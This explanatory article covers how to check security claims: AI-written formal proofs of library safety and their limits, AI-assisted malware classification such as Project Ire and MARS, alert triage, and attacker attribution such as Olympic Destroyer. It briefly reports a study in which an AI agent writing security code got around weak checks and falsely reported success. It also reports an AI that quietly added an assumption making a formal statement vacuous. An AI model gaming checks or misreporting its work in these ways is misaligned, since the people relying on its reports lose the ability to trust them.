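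Anthropic and Theorem turned 239 of the libraries' existing fuzz tests into statements that, for every input under 64 megabytes, the program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed internal check. No amount of fuzzing could have covered all these inputs, because the number of them has more than 150 million digits.

Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that the proofs run to about 180 million lines. A person reading one line per second without a break would take almost six years to read them. The checker in a proof system called Rocq checks them instead.

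Claude also found and patched bugs along the way. The Russian technology site OpenNET, in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), reports hundreds that fuzzing had missed, including a memory overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. The developers of the Monad blockchain write on category.xyz that attempts at a proof exposed bugs Claude Opus 4.8 had overlooked. A proof has to cover the difficult cases that a reviewer can skip.

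The comparison with seL4's 20 person-years exaggerates the progress somewhat. The seL4 team proved that the kernel does exactly what its specification requires, which is a much stronger property than not crashing, since a library that never crashes may still return wrong answers. Still, proving the weaker property for 123 libraries in weeks would not have been feasible before AI could write the proofs.

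The guarantee applies only to single-threaded programs with a fixed amount of memory, so it doesn't cover flaws that arise when parts of a program run at the same time and interfere with each other. It also covers only code that the 239 tests reach, and FuzzingBrain's audit showed that some OSS-Fuzz tests are faulty. Finally, the programs were compiled for RISC-V, a processor design with a relatively simple instruction set, but Anthropic acknowledges that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM chips.

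Proofs for ordinary computers are harder. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof that covers an x86 program from start to exit. A routine that compares two pieces of text takes 14 instructions in the RISC-V version and 316 in the optimised x86 version that the team had to analyse. The proof assumes one specific processor, an operating system that never refuses certain requests for memory, and no interference from outside the program.

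### What a person still has to check

Leip points out that people can share some of the remaining work, because everyone can reuse a proof checker or processor model once it has been checked. The rest has to be done for each program.

| Part | How often people have to check it | What a mistake can lead to |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Once per version, for all its users | A false proof that passes |
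| Model of the processor and operating system | Once per platform | A proof that doesn't apply to the real machine |
| Compiler and supporting code, if the proof doesn't cover them | Once per version | A correct program that runs incorrectly |
| Specification | For every program | A valid proof of the wrong property |
| Code outside the proof | For every program, after every change | Ordinary flaws |

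The specification is usually the hardest part. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example from mathematics. An AI system had to translate the false step "3ˣ = 5, so 3ˣ⁺² = 51" into formal language (the right answer is 45). It quietly added the assumption that *x* is a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the formal statement applied to nothing, and the checker would accept a proof of it. A security specification can fail in the same way, for example by assuming that an input is never longer than the space reserved for it.

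Tolmach and Klaus work for Runtime Verification, which sells this kind of expertise, but the studies they cite support their concern. In one, 89.5% of an AI agent's formal statements compiled, but only 60.5% had the intended meaning. In another, AI judges missed a quarter of the failures in AI-written specifications. The model of the program can be wrong too. When researchers asked Claude for a formal description of the data store etcd, it essentially described a textbook algorithm. The description passed every check but had little to do with etcd's code.

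Experts make these mistakes as well. Symbolic Software (2026) reported three bugs in the verified part of libcrux, a cryptography library. Two were in the mathematical specification, and the third was in a proof that the documentation described as complete.

Proof checkers have also accepted invalid proofs, though Kleppmann had called it virtually impossible to sneak one past them. On 25 July 2026, someone published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. It relied on a bug in Lean, a widely used proof system. According to Openwall (2026), both Lean and an independent checker accepted it. Within three days, another programmer had traced the trick to the bug. In September, Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) demonstrated another bug, which affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1.

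These were deliberate tricks, so they give little reason to doubt ordinary proofs. Anyone can also rerun old proofs on a repaired checker, which takes only computing time. The risk is greater when an AI system is under pressure to get a proof accepted. In *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), an AI agent that wrote security code tried to get around weak checks and reported success.

### A flaw underneath a verified program

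Ten AI agents built lean-zip, a version of zlib written and verified in Lean. One of its main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any data under a gigabyte returns the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes) describes how a programmer set a Claude agent to attack lean-zip. He first removed the proofs and documentation so that the agent wouldn't learn that the code was verified and give up.

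The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, completing more than 105 million test runs. It found no memory errors in the verified code, but found two flaws that the proofs didn't cover.

The more serious flaw was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program needs to run. When a program requested an enormous amount of memory, the size calculation overflowed and the runtime reserved a tiny space instead. The program could then write far beyond that space. Lean's proofs depend on the runtime working correctly, which it did not. Lean's developers confirmed and fixed the flaw on 14 April 2026 in a release that contained no other changes, according to the release notes from Lean (2026).

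The other flaw was in the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives. It used the size stated in an archive without checking it, so a tiny file could make the program run out of memory and crash. Nobody had proved anything about that part, so the flaw did not come from a failed assumption. A user who had heard only that lean-zip was "verified" could easily have missed that the proofs did not cover it.

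By itself, the compression theorem covers only files that lean-zip's own compressor produced, but an attacker would send a file made some other way.

### From "never crashes" to "secure"

People can easily check a proof that code lacks a certain kind of flaw when they can state the required property exactly and reuse that statement for other programs. Memory safety is the best example, since "never write outside your own memory" means the same for a web browser as for a compression library. But a memory-safe program could still have other flaws, such as sending a user's password to a stranger.

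People can also state some richer properties exactly. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, proved several of them for the library behind the messaging app Signal, including forward secrecy, which keeps old messages safe if someone later steals a key. Cryptographers had spent years defining such properties. The proof has about 6.5 million lines and rests on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor descriptions that people have to trust. Those trusted lines amount to only one for every 250 lines of proof, but they are three times the length of seL4's code.

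For most software, nobody has written such definitions. A proof could show that a clinic's booking system follows its access rules, but the clinic has to decide what the rules should be. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) is very optimistic about the technology but says the label "formally verified" doesn't fill him with confidence, because people use it for many different things. It helps to ask which property someone proved, for which version of the program, and under which assumptions.

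An attacker can also bypass the verified part. In April 2026 the cryptocurrency project KelpDAO lost $292 million, although every audited component on the blockchain had worked as specified. According to Runtime Verification (2026), the break-in happened in the surrounding operational systems, which the specifications didn't describe.

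## Is this file or activity malicious?

Patches and proofs concern programs whose developers want them to be safe. Security analysts also judge files from strangers, some of whom write malware and try to hide what it does. *Humans vs. Machines in Malware Classification* (Aonzo, Han and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that a typical antivirus company collects more than 350,000 suspicious programs a day. Professional analysts often classify a file in under 30 seconds, but at 30 seconds per file the company would still need about 365 of them working eight-hour days.

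Software therefore makes most decisions. Microsoft reports that its Defender antivirus usually reaches a verdict in a fraction of a second. Analysts get the files the software can't classify and check verdicts that somebody disputes.

### Four ways to examine a file

| Method | What the analyst does | Typical cost | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known signatures | Compares the file with fingerprints and code patterns of known malware | A fraction of a second of computing | New malware, and old malware that someone has altered |
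| File structure | Looks at the text inside the file, the publisher's digital signature and the system functions the file can call | Seconds of computing and a few minutes of reading | Compressed or encrypted content, and abilities the program never uses |
| Observation in an isolated machine (a sandbox) | Runs the file and records its changes to files and settings and its network connections | Minutes | Anything the program didn't do during that run |
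| Reverse engineering | Reconstructs what the program does from its machine code | Often hours or days of expert work | Code the program downloads later, and the purpose of the code |

A signature match is quick to confirm, but it shows only that somebody has already judged the same file, or a similar one, to be malicious, and that judgment may have been wrong.

Running the file produces new evidence. *MARS* (Choi, 2026) recorded programs for 60 seconds each in a virtual machine, and the full analysis of each took three to four minutes. A malicious program may do nothing suspicious during the recording because it is waiting for a certain date, a command from its operator or a click from its user.

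In *When Malware Changed Its Mind*, Avllazagaj, Zhu and colleagues measured how much a program's behavior varies between computers, using records of 7.6 million program runs on 5.4 million real Windows computers in 2018. The number of actions a program took varied six times as much between computers for malware as for benign software. The Ramnit worm took certain steps only on a vulnerable version of Windows 7, and only if it lacked administrator rights, so an analyst with a different version would never have seen them. A single run was therefore inconclusive, but file names collected from three computers covered 90% of a program's runs on average, and using more than four added little.

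Reverse engineering is the most thorough of the four methods, and with AI it takes much less effort. *Frontier AI can now reverse-engineer software binaries* (Popular AI, 2026) quotes OpenAI's results on SRE-Bench, a set of challenges built from compiled programs. GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of them at the first attempt, against 55.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. *AI reverse engineering let researchers add a new feature to Slack* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the security company Intezer used AI to rebuild source code for the messaging program Slack, Apple's Finder and a Turla backdoor (a program that gives an intruder hidden access). Analysts will soon have far more descriptions of what programs do, but they will still have to interpret them.

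### Why there is no general test

Sanitizers work because some memory errors are wrong in every program, whereas hardly any action is always malicious. Aonzo's test files included TeamViewer, which support staff use to control a customer's computer remotely with the customer's permission, and NanoCore, which gives intruders the same kind of control without it.

Even signs of concealment are ambiguous. Malware writers make their code hard to read so that analysts can't follow it, but game companies do the same to deter copying.

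Evidence of one behaviour may also be scattered across a program. Qian, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Malaika*, describe a phone app in which one function reads incoming text messages and queues them, and another part of the app later sends them over the network. A tool that follows direct calls between functions can miss the connection. In their view, AI systems commonly fail at this work by making overconfident claims from partial evidence, and less often by overlooking the suspicious code.

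It is also mathematically impossible to write a program that can determine, for every program, whether that program will ever perform a given action. Even with a perfect list of a program's actions, an analyst would still have to ask whether the computer's owner had agreed to them.

Companies define malware differently. Microsoft has a category of "potentially unwanted" apps, which it says aren't malware even though they may secretly use a computer to generate cryptocurrency. The Finnish security company F-Secure puts hacking tools in its potentially unwanted category. Whether it is correct to call a hacking tool "malicious" could therefore depend on which company's rules are used. Similarly, an AI scanner's classification of bugs in curl as vulnerabilities differed from that of curl's maintainers.

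### Three claims about the same file

An analyst's report on a file may contain three claims that need very different checks:

1. **The file contains this behaviour at this place.** "This function shuts down antivirus programs" is a claim that another analyst can look up. She opens the function and reads it, or runs it in a sandbox and watches what happens.
2. **The file is malicious.** This requires a judgment about purpose. A program that shuts down antivirus software may belong to an intruder or to a company that is testing its own defences. The analyst looks for behaviour that has no innocent explanation, or for several behaviours that make sense together only as an attack.
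3. **The file is benign.** This means that nothing in the file would do harm on any computer at any time. Like "this code has no flaws", it is an absence claim, with the added difficulty that the file's author may have worked hard to hide the evidence.

People rarely establish the third claim by examining the code. Instead, they check that a publisher they trust has signed the file, which is quick but depends on whether the publisher deserves that trust.

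### What 110 people got right

Aonzo and colleagues built an online game to find out what information people use to classify files. The players were 38 experts, mostly from industry, and 72 students who were new to malware analysis. Each had an hour to judge 20 files, 11 malicious and 9 benign. They started with an empty report on each file and could reveal up to 15 kinds of information, such as its network activity or publisher's signature. Each kind of information they revealed lowered the score they could earn.

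Experts classified 16.1 of the 20 files correctly on average, and novices 13.7. Guessing would have given about 10. Nobody got all 20 right, and even the five experts with at least ten years' experience each made two or three mistakes.

The experts misjudged 15% of the malicious files and 26% of the benign ones. They also looked at more information for benign files, presumably because they had to rule out every sign of bad intent. Both results fit the idea that it is harder to confirm that a file is benign, but the sample had only nine benign files, and two of them were each misjudged by more than 60% of the experts. One was part of the video game *Fallout 4*. The other was a harmless tool the researchers wrote to open websites when the user pressed certain keys, which required intercepting keystrokes, as password-stealing programs do.

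The error rate at work is probably lower than in the game, where players had three minutes per file and lost points for being thorough. But overconfidence is a concern in both settings. For about half of the experts, mistakes outnumbered the answers they said they were unsure about, so asking experts where they have doubts won't find all their errors.

The researchers also trained two machine-learning classifiers on 21,944 files. With all the information, both performed about as well as an average expert. With only the information that experts had chosen to look at, they did worse than random guessing. The classifiers relied heavily on the file's structure, and the most useful item was the section that stores things like icons and menus, which people almost never opened. People preferred to look at what the program did when it ran. An analyst therefore can't check such a classifier's verdict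 just by reviewing the information it used, which may mean nothing to her, and has to examine the file again in her own way.

### Project Ire

Microsoft designed Project Ire, an AI agent it announced in August 2025, so that an analyst could retrace its steps. Ire reverse-engineers a file without any information about its origin. It identifies the file type and the parts worth examining, maps how the program's functions connect, and then uses tools to analyze the important ones. After each step, it adds the result to a "chain of evidence", a log that links its findings to particular functions. It then writes a report and classifies the file as malicious or benign.

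Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* gives results from two tests:

| Test files | Precision | Recall | Benign files wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public Windows drivers | 0.98 | 0.83 | 2% |
| Nearly 4,000 files awaiting expert review | 0.89 | 0.26 | 4% |

Drivers are programs that let Windows control hardware. The malicious drivers came from a public database and the benign ones from Microsoft's update service, so the language models may have seen information about some of them during training. The second, much harder test used files that were created after the models' training ended and that none of Microsoft's other automated tools had been able to classify.

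Precision barely fell in the second test, but recall fell by more than two-thirds. Microsoft doesn't publish the underlying counts, but one can work out approximate numbers from the percentages by assuming exactly 4,000 files:

| | Malicious | Benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ire flagged the file | 580 | 70 | 650 |
| Ire did not flag it | 1,640 | 1,710 | 3,350 |

Of the three claims, Ire was good at supporting "malicious", because it was right about nine times out of ten when it flagged one of these files. It was of little use for "benign", because roughly half of the files it didn't flag were malware. About 55% of all the files were malicious, so an analyst learned almost nothing from a clean result. Ire could have saved experts some work on the 650 flagged files, but the other 3,350 still needed a full review.

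These figures also depend on the answers that Microsoft treated as correct, and its announcement doesn't explain how it established them. The most likely source is the expert review that the files were waiting for. But experts can be wrong. Microsoft research manager Mike Walker said in Help Net Security's *Project Ire* that in several cases the agent contradicted a human expert and turned out to be right.

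#### What Ire's validator checks

Microsoft says that malware classification "lacks a computable validator", meaning that no program can test whether a verdict is true and that only expert review can settle the question. Ire's component called a validator does a more limited check. It compares the claims in Ire's report with the chain of evidence and with statements from Microsoft's reverse engineers. This can catch an unsupported claim, but it can't determine whether well-supported claims together show a malicious purpose.

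One of Microsoft's examples is a tool that finds and shuts down antivirus programs. Ire correctly identified the function responsible, but it mislabeled another function as one meant to hinder analysts. The validator marked that label as unsupported, and Microsoft later traced the mistake to the software that translates machine code into readable form. The verdict of "malicious" was still correct, so scoring only verdicts would have missed the error.

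Microsoft's *Ire identifies another LOTUSLITE specimen* (2026) describes a later case, from June 2026, in which Ire correctly classified a variant of a known backdoor as malicious in a single run. One function's name suggested that it dealt with a network driver, but it actually made the malware start automatically with Windows. Ire noted the suspicious name but didn't claim that the program intercepted network traffic. A report that made that claim could have sent defenders looking for behaviour that didn't exist.

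This is one success on a selected file. Microsoft's researchers found the file by searching for programs that behaved like the known backdoor, so they had good reason to expect malware. They also repeated that the field has "no automatic validator". They haven't published new precision and recall figures with this result, and Microsoft's *Project Ire* web page still gives the 2025 driver results.

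### MARS and the price of itemised verdicts

If people can look up individual claims but not verdicts, it seems sensible to have an AI list its claims and to calculate the verdict from them with a fixed formula. Choi tested this in July and August 2026 on 1,195 Windows and Linux programs, about half of them malicious. Six language models each judged the programs in two ways, using the same evidence about file structure. In the direct method, the model labelled the program benign, suspicious, malicious or unknown. In the itemised method, it listed claims about the program, and a formula turned them into a label.

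Each claim had a category with a fixed weight and a severity from 1 to 5, which the formula converted into a multiplier between 0.55 and 1.5:

score = sum of (category weight × severity multiplier)

Suppose a model's output contains three claims about a program: it uses suspicious system functions (weight 2.2, severity 4), contains web addresses (weight 1, severity 3) and has a trusted signature (weight −1.5, severity 3). The severity multipliers are 1.25, 1 and 1, so the score is 2.75 + 1 − 1.5 = 2.25. Choi set the limit for "benign" separately for each model, using other programs whose labels he knew. This program would be labeled benign under GLM-5.2's limit of 3.025 but suspicious under Qwen3.5's limit of 1.75.

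| Model | Direct verdict correct | Itemised verdict correct | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.0% | 73.1% | 20.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 86.7% | 71.5% | 15.2 |
| GLM-5.2 | 96.8% | 85.3% | 11.5 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 99.7% | 90.6% | 9.0 |
| Gemma4-31B | 90.9% | 85.2% | 5.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 89.8% | 86.1% | 3.7 |

The direct method performed better than the other method with all six models. (Differences may not match exactly because of rounding.) It was also slightly cheaper with five of them, though both methods cost less than a cent per file in model fees.

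High scores on this collection are weak evidence that a model understands what programs do, because superficial facts also predict which files are malicious. In the collection, 88.3% of the 32-bit Windows programs were malicious, but only 14.3% of the 64-bit ones. A simple classifier given only the type of processor a program was built for reached 86.9% balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on malicious and benign files) on Windows programs and 84.3% on Linux programs. With four more superficial facts, such as file size, it reached 93.6% on Windows, slightly above the six models' average of 92.4% with the direct method. The comparison between the two methods is more trustworthy because both were tested on the same files, and the direct method usually still scored higher when Choi compared only programs for the same processor type.

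#### Accuracy against inspectability

Choi's results suggest that a reviewer may have to accept a less accurate verdict to get one she can inspect. With the itemised method, she can see how much each claim contributed to the verdict. She can also change the weights and recalculate old verdicts without rerunning the model, even if it is no longer available. A direct verdict can come with a written explanation, but the explanation may not be the real reason for the verdict.

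One likely cause of the difference is that a sum treats claims separately, while their meaning depends on how they combine. Intercepting keystrokes is normal for a shortcut tool and sending data is normal for a browser, but a program that sends out the keystrokes it intercepts is suspicious. The direct method stayed 2.2 to 16.1 points ahead in balanced accuracy even when Choi used the correct answers to pick the best limit for each model.

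This is evidence against one formula, whose designer set the weights by hand, not against itemised claims in general. In older results from a model since withdrawn by its provider, the itemised method did better by 16.3 points. A team could also use the direct verdict and give the reviewer the claims as a guide, as long as she remembers that they didn't produce the verdict.

The study's larger gap is that no expert checked whether the claims were true, and being able to inspect a calculation helps a reviewer only if she can trust its inputs. Choi could reproduce all 9,456 stored verdicts exactly from the claims, but this shows only that the arithmetic was repeatable. When he applied MARS's usual scoring rules to the same claims, just 49.5% of the labels stayed the same.

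### Are the claims themselves right?

In *Is "Knowing It's Malicious" Enough?*, Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2026) compared AI claims about malware with reports by human experts. They collected 230 malicious Android apps and 62 reports from security companies that described what these apps did. They asked seven language models to describe what each app did and name the functions that proved it. Each piece of evidence consisted of an action, the thing it affected and a target, such as "steal", "text messages" and "the attacker's server".

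The models were fairly good at finding relevant code. Three other language models judged that the functions they named supported their claims 58% to 92% of the time, depending on which model made them. But the scores for matching the experts' evidence, which combine precision and recall, were only 7% to 30%. The models recognised suspicious pieces of code but often failed to combine them into what the experts had described.

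One app showed a fake Instagram login page and sent the passwords to a remote server. The model correctly identified ordinary advertising and analytics components that were also in the app, but it misjudged the app's purpose and classified it as benign.

A program can check part of such a report. One test checked only whether the functions a model named existed in the material it had received, and the models scored from 69% to 93%. Invented functions are as easy to spot in these reports as they were in curl's fabricated vulnerability reports. A reader who understands the code is needed to decide whether a real function proves the claim.

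All seven models are old, and current ones would very likely score higher. The newest, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were from 2025. The expert evidence also had weaknesses. Several apps from the same malware family often shared one report, which could mention behaviour that a particular app lacked. GPT-5 converted the reports into the three-part form, and four researchers who reviewed the results found 28 errors to correct.

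### How antivirus labels become the truth

Expert reports are too scarce for large tests, so researchers often use antivirus results as the correct answers. They submit a file to VirusTotal, a service that checks it with about 70 antivirus products, and count how many flag it as malicious. The results often differ between products, so researchers have to choose how many flags are enough to label a file malicious.

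Aonzo and colleagues counted a file as malware if more than 21 products flagged it. Their benign files came from a moderated software collection, and they discarded any that more than three products flagged. This is a sensible way to avoid wrong labels, but it also removes many files that are hard to judge. A classifier will therefore be more accurate on the remaining files than an analyst should expect it to be on the doubtful ones she has to judge. Project Ire's two tests show how large the difference can be.

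Labels also change. On 28 May 2026, one of 72 products on VirusTotal flagged the backdoor variant that Ire later examined. A week later, seven of 70 did, including Microsoft's own. A researcher who labelled files with three or fewer detections benign would have wrongly counted a false alarm against a detector that called this file malicious in May. By June, the file would have been in the undecided group. Waiting a few months before labelling files gives antivirus companies time to catch up, but then the test no longer covers the newest malware.

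Suppose that 5% of the labels in a test are wrong. A perfect detector would disagree with all of those labels and score 95%. A detector that had learned to copy the antivirus products, including their mistakes, would score 100% while being right only 95% of the time, so the test would rank the worse detector first. When two detectors score 97% and 98%, the difference may therefore come from the wrong labels and not show which detector is better.

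Antivirus labels also influence people. In Aonzo's game, the report on a harmless program for viewing disk usage showed that five antivirus products had flagged it. Among players who looked at those labels, 82% of experts classified the program correctly, but only 33% of novices did. Another file was spyware whose report listed no detections. All 28 experts who looked at the empty list recognised the file as malicious, compared with 80% of the novices who looked. Experts seem to treat antivirus labels as one clue among several. If novices do the labelling, they can repeat the products' mistakes, and their labels can then be mistaken for independent confirmation.

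### Checking an intrusion alert

Many organisations have a security operations centre, a team that watches their computers and networks for signs of a break-in. Monitoring software alerts the team when activity matches a rule or looks unusual, for example when an employee's account copies a customer database to an outside server at two in the morning.

The three kinds of claim apply here too. The analyst can confirm from the logs that the copy took place, provided the system kept them and nobody altered them. To decide whether it was malicious, she needs information about the organisation, such as whether anyone had scheduled a backup, who owns the outside server, whether the account has done this before and where its user logged in from. Phoning the employee is often the quickest check. She cannot establish the third claim, that no intruder is in the network, from one alert.

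Some alerts are false because the software misread an event. Others describe the event correctly, but the organisation had allowed it, as with a scheduled backup. Better detection wouldn't remove the second kind, because the software would need access to the backup schedule.

#### Why good detectors still produce mostly false alarms

Malicious events are rare compared with ordinary ones, so even a low error rate can produce enough false alerts to take up an analyst's day. Suppose a system examines 100,000 events, of which 100 are malicious, and performs as well as Ire did on drivers, catching 83% of the malicious events and wrongly flagging 2% of the others. It would raise 83 true alerts and 1,998 false ones, a precision of 0.04. Ire's precision was 0.98 in a test where roughly half the files were malicious. If each alert takes ten minutes to check, the team would spend 347 hours, or about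 4.2 hours per real detection.

This volume affects how well analysts check each alert. Microsoft reports that its malware analysts often suffer from alert fatigue, and that it has no easy way to compare how different people classify threats over time. An analyst who has just dismissed 50 false alarms may look less carefully at the next alert, and her colleagues would have trouble noticing.

#### Tests of AI reviewers

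An AI system could review alerts before a person sees them. Zheng and colleagues tested this on suspicious apps, a narrower task than investigating an intrusion. They mixed 25 benign apps with 230 malicious ones to imitate the false alarms that reach a security team. The models rejected between 36% and 88% of the false alarms. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rejected the most but kept only 90% of the real malware, while Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 98% of the malware but rejected only 48% of the false alarms.

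If a reviewer with Claude's two rates handled the 2,081 alerts in the example above, about 314 would remain, 74 of them true. Checking time would fall from 347 hours to about 52, but the reviewer would discard nine true alerts before a person saw them. Whether the time saved justifies missing those nine depends on what they were. The calculation also assumes that the rates would carry over to these alerts, which is optimistic. The test included only 25 benign apps, so the actual rate of rejecting benign apps could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 96%. Network intrusions also involve evidence from many machines, which the test didn't include.

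When the researchers added basic facts about each app, such as its name, version and signing details, Claude rejected all the false alarms and Gemini's rate rose from 48% to 83%. The models' ability to match the experts' evidence hardly changed, so they were probably relying more on each app's apparent origin than on a better reading of the code. Human analysts use the same shortcut when they check who signed a file, and it is reasonable unless an attacker has gained control of a trusted name or account.

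AI can also write the rules that raise alerts, and these are easier to test. Botelho (2026), in *Threat Hunting to Detection Engineering, Part 2*, had Claude write eight rules after analysing a piece of malware without running it. Claude then ran the malware in an isolated machine, and four of the eight rules failed to raise an alert. After Claude revised them, all eight worked. The machine cost about 36 cents to rent. Botelho works for LimaCharlie, which sells the monitoring software he used, but anyone with the sample could repeat the test. The test shows that the rules catch this malware on this machine. The team would have to run them on ordinary activity to find out how often they raise false alarms.

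Wrongly dismissed alerts are harder to count than false alarms. Whoever investigates a false alarm can discover the mistake, but a wrongly dismissed alert looks like any other closed case until the intruder does something noticeable. A team can have a second analyst re-examine a random sample of dismissed alerts. If she checks 300 and finds no mistakes, up to about 1% of the dismissals could still be wrong, or more if she overlooks the same things as the first analyst.

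## Who carried out the attack?

Attribution is a judgment about which person, group or state carried out an attack on a network. Police need an attribution before they can make an arrest, and governments need one before they can impose sanctions.

"North Korea robbed the exchange" sounds like a single claim, but analysts usually reach it through a chain of four:

| Claim | What a checker needs | What the public usually gets |
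|---|---|---|
| These break-ins are connected | Copies of the malware and details of the servers | Often enough technical detail to repeat part of the work |
| One group carried them out | Records of many past attacks, mostly held by security companies and governments | A summary and some examples |
| The group works for a certain sponsor | Evidence linking its members to an organisation | Selected findings |
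| A certain person or government ordered the attack | Intercepted messages, informants or internal documents | Usually just a statement |

*Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) divides attribution into three levels. Technical analysts establish how the intruders got in. Operational analysts combine this with other information to work out what kind of attacker was involved, and senior officials judge who was responsible and why. Uncertainty tends to grow from one level to the next because the questions become broader and the evidence less relevant to them. For example, investigators can learn from an attacker's code how it entered a computer, but rarely why someone put it there.

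If an analyst is 90% sure of each of the four claims, given the ones before it, she should be 66% sure of the whole chain (0.9⁴). That figure is too low if she has direct evidence about the sponsor. An intercepted call in which an official orders the break-in would support all four claims at once.

Intelligence agencies sometimes have evidence beyond the digital traces. In 1998, American investigators discovered that intruders had been stealing files from the Defense Department, NASA and several universities. A military task force started with the digital traces, then added intercepted communications, human sources and overhead pictures of suspected buildings, which could show whether anyone had recently installed communications equipment. According to Rid and Buchanan, who interviewed former members of the investigation, only these other sources let investigators attribute the break-ins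 to the Russian government with reasonable certainty. An outsider couldn't have repeated that check.

Occasionally a company publishes nearly the whole chain of evidence. In 2014, a researcher at the security company CrowdStrike used registration records to trace the online name "cpyy", which had turned up in several coordinated break-ins, to a man in Shanghai. The man's online photo album had an "office" folder with pictures of military hats and of buildings that the researcher matched to the headquarters of a Chinese army unit. A reader could follow each step, but the photos connected the man to a workplace without showing who had ordered the break-ins. Rid and Buchanan found the evidence convincing but note that two other leading companies, FireEye and Kaspersky, were more sceptical of research into online identities.

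### What outsiders can check and attackers can fake

| Evidence | Example from Rid and Buchanan | Can an outsider check it? | Can an attacker fake it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar code | The spying program Duqu shared rare components with Stuxnet, which damaged Iranian centrifuges | Yes, with copies of both | Yes, by copying parts of known malware |
| Servers and web addresses | Groups reuse the same ones to save money | Partly, from registration records | Partly, by hijacking or renting machines |
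| Working hours | Chinese officers' systems went quiet at lunchtime, at night and on weekends | Only with the activity records | Easily |
| Language | The malware Careto contained Spanish slang | Yes, with a copy | Fairly easily |
| Targets | One program searched for "NATO" and "EU Energy Dialogue" | Partly | Yes, but real targets cost effort |
| Intelligence sources | Intercepted calls and emails | No | Outsiders can't tell |

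Even genuine clues can fit several suspects. Working hours in Shanghai are also working hours in Singapore, Manila and Perth. Code that anyone can download is weak evidence of who used it, which is why the rarity of Duqu's shared components mattered so much.

It is harder for attackers to fake an expensive capability than to plant a Spanish word in their code. Whoever built Stuxnet needed detailed knowledge of one Iranian plant and probably a set of the same centrifuges to test it on. Those requirements rule out nearly everybody, but they don't show which of the few remaining governments built it.

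Investigators can also fill a gap in the evidence with what they expect to be true. Rid and Buchanan imagine Saudi investigators who trace an attack to local Shia activists and then assume that Iran gave the orders, although they have found no evidence connecting the activists to Iran.

Rid and Buchanan are fairly optimistic about attribution. They argue that a single mistake may be enough to get an intruder caught, and that intruders reliably make mistakes. The published cases support this, but they are a biased sample. Most of their convincing evidence exists because an operator made a mistake, and if an attacker successfully framed someone else, the literature would record the false attribution as correct.

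### Olympic Destroyer

In February 2018, malware now known as Olympic Destroyer hit the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. Kaspersky's analysts, who had administrator access to an affected server in a local hotel, described their investigation on Securelist, the company's research site. One component, a wiper, destroyed files by overwriting them with zeros in blocks of 4,096 bytes, much like earlier malware from the Lazarus Group, which investigators associate with North Korea. But the Lazarus wiper also renamed and deleted each file, so the analysts considered the similarity only a weak link.

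They then found what looked like a much stronger clue in the wiper's Rich header, a small hidden record that Microsoft's programming tools add to most Windows programs. The header lists the tools that built the program and how many parts each tool produced. The wiper's header was identical to one in the Lazarus malware. According to SecurityWeek, the only files in Kaspersky's database with the same header were known Lazarus components.

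The analysts exposed the false trail by showing that somebody had copied the Lazarus header into the wiper. They compared the header with the program it was supposed to describe. The header listed the parts of a program built with Visual Studio 6, an old version of Microsoft's tools. But the wiper referred to a Windows component that didn't exist when that version came out, and it began with a piece of code that only Visual Studio 2010 produces. When the analysts built an almost identical program with the 2010 version, it had a completely different header.

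They also found another copy of the wiper, uploaded from France to a malware-scanning service on the day of the attack. According to its timestamp, it was built shortly after the attack on the hotels. Its header appeared genuine, and it no longer waited 60 minutes before shutting the computer down. Kaspersky thinks the attackers were in a hurry and forgot to add the fake header. Timestamps can also be forged, but this one fits the other evidence.

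Anyone with the files and the right expertise can repeat the comparison, so the forgery is among the easiest attribution findings to check. But the finding doesn't identify the forger or even rule out Lazarus, which could have planted a clumsy copy of its own header as a double bluff, though that seems far-fetched. Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag* called the attacker's identity an open question, but mentioned that the attackers had used a commercial privacy service and a hosting company, both previously used by Sofacy, a Russian-speaking group. Many other people use such services, so this was only a lead.

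Governments went further in October 2020, more than two and a half years after the attack. CCDCOE's *Olympic Destroyer (2018)*, an entry in a legal reference work from a NATO-accredited research centre, cites the British government's statement of 19 October, which blamed Russia. On the same day, the US Justice Department announced charges against six Russian military intelligence officers. These announcements added named suspects and the claims of governments that could draw on secret sources. But Russia doesn't extradite its citizens, so a court may never test the case. An outside reader can still confirm that the header was forged much more easily than who carried out the attack.

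### When an attribution is confirmed

An indictment is stronger evidence than a press statement because prosecutors have to be ready to defend it in court, but it may still reveal little. In May 2014, the United States charged five Chinese army officers with hacking. The indictment listed six victims, the data taken from them and the times of some thefts. According to Rid and Buchanan, though, it gave fewer forensic details than a report on the same unit that the security company Mandiant had published 15 months earlier.

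Investigators can better confirm who carried out an attack when police can reach the suspect. Hector Monsegur, a leader of the hacking collective Anonymous, once forgot to hide his internet address before connecting to the group's chat system, which the FBI had compromised. The police arrested him, and he pleaded guilty. A guilty plea is not perfect evidence, because defendants may want a lighter sentence, but Monsegur's was consistent with a record that investigators had obtained independently.

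Public claims of responsibility are weaker evidence. A group calling itself the Cutting Sword of Justice claimed the 2012 attack that disabled 30,000 computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco. The group named no members or sponsor, so even if its claim was true, the people behind the attack remained unidentified. A claim is more convincing if it includes something only the intruder should have, such as unpublished stolen files.

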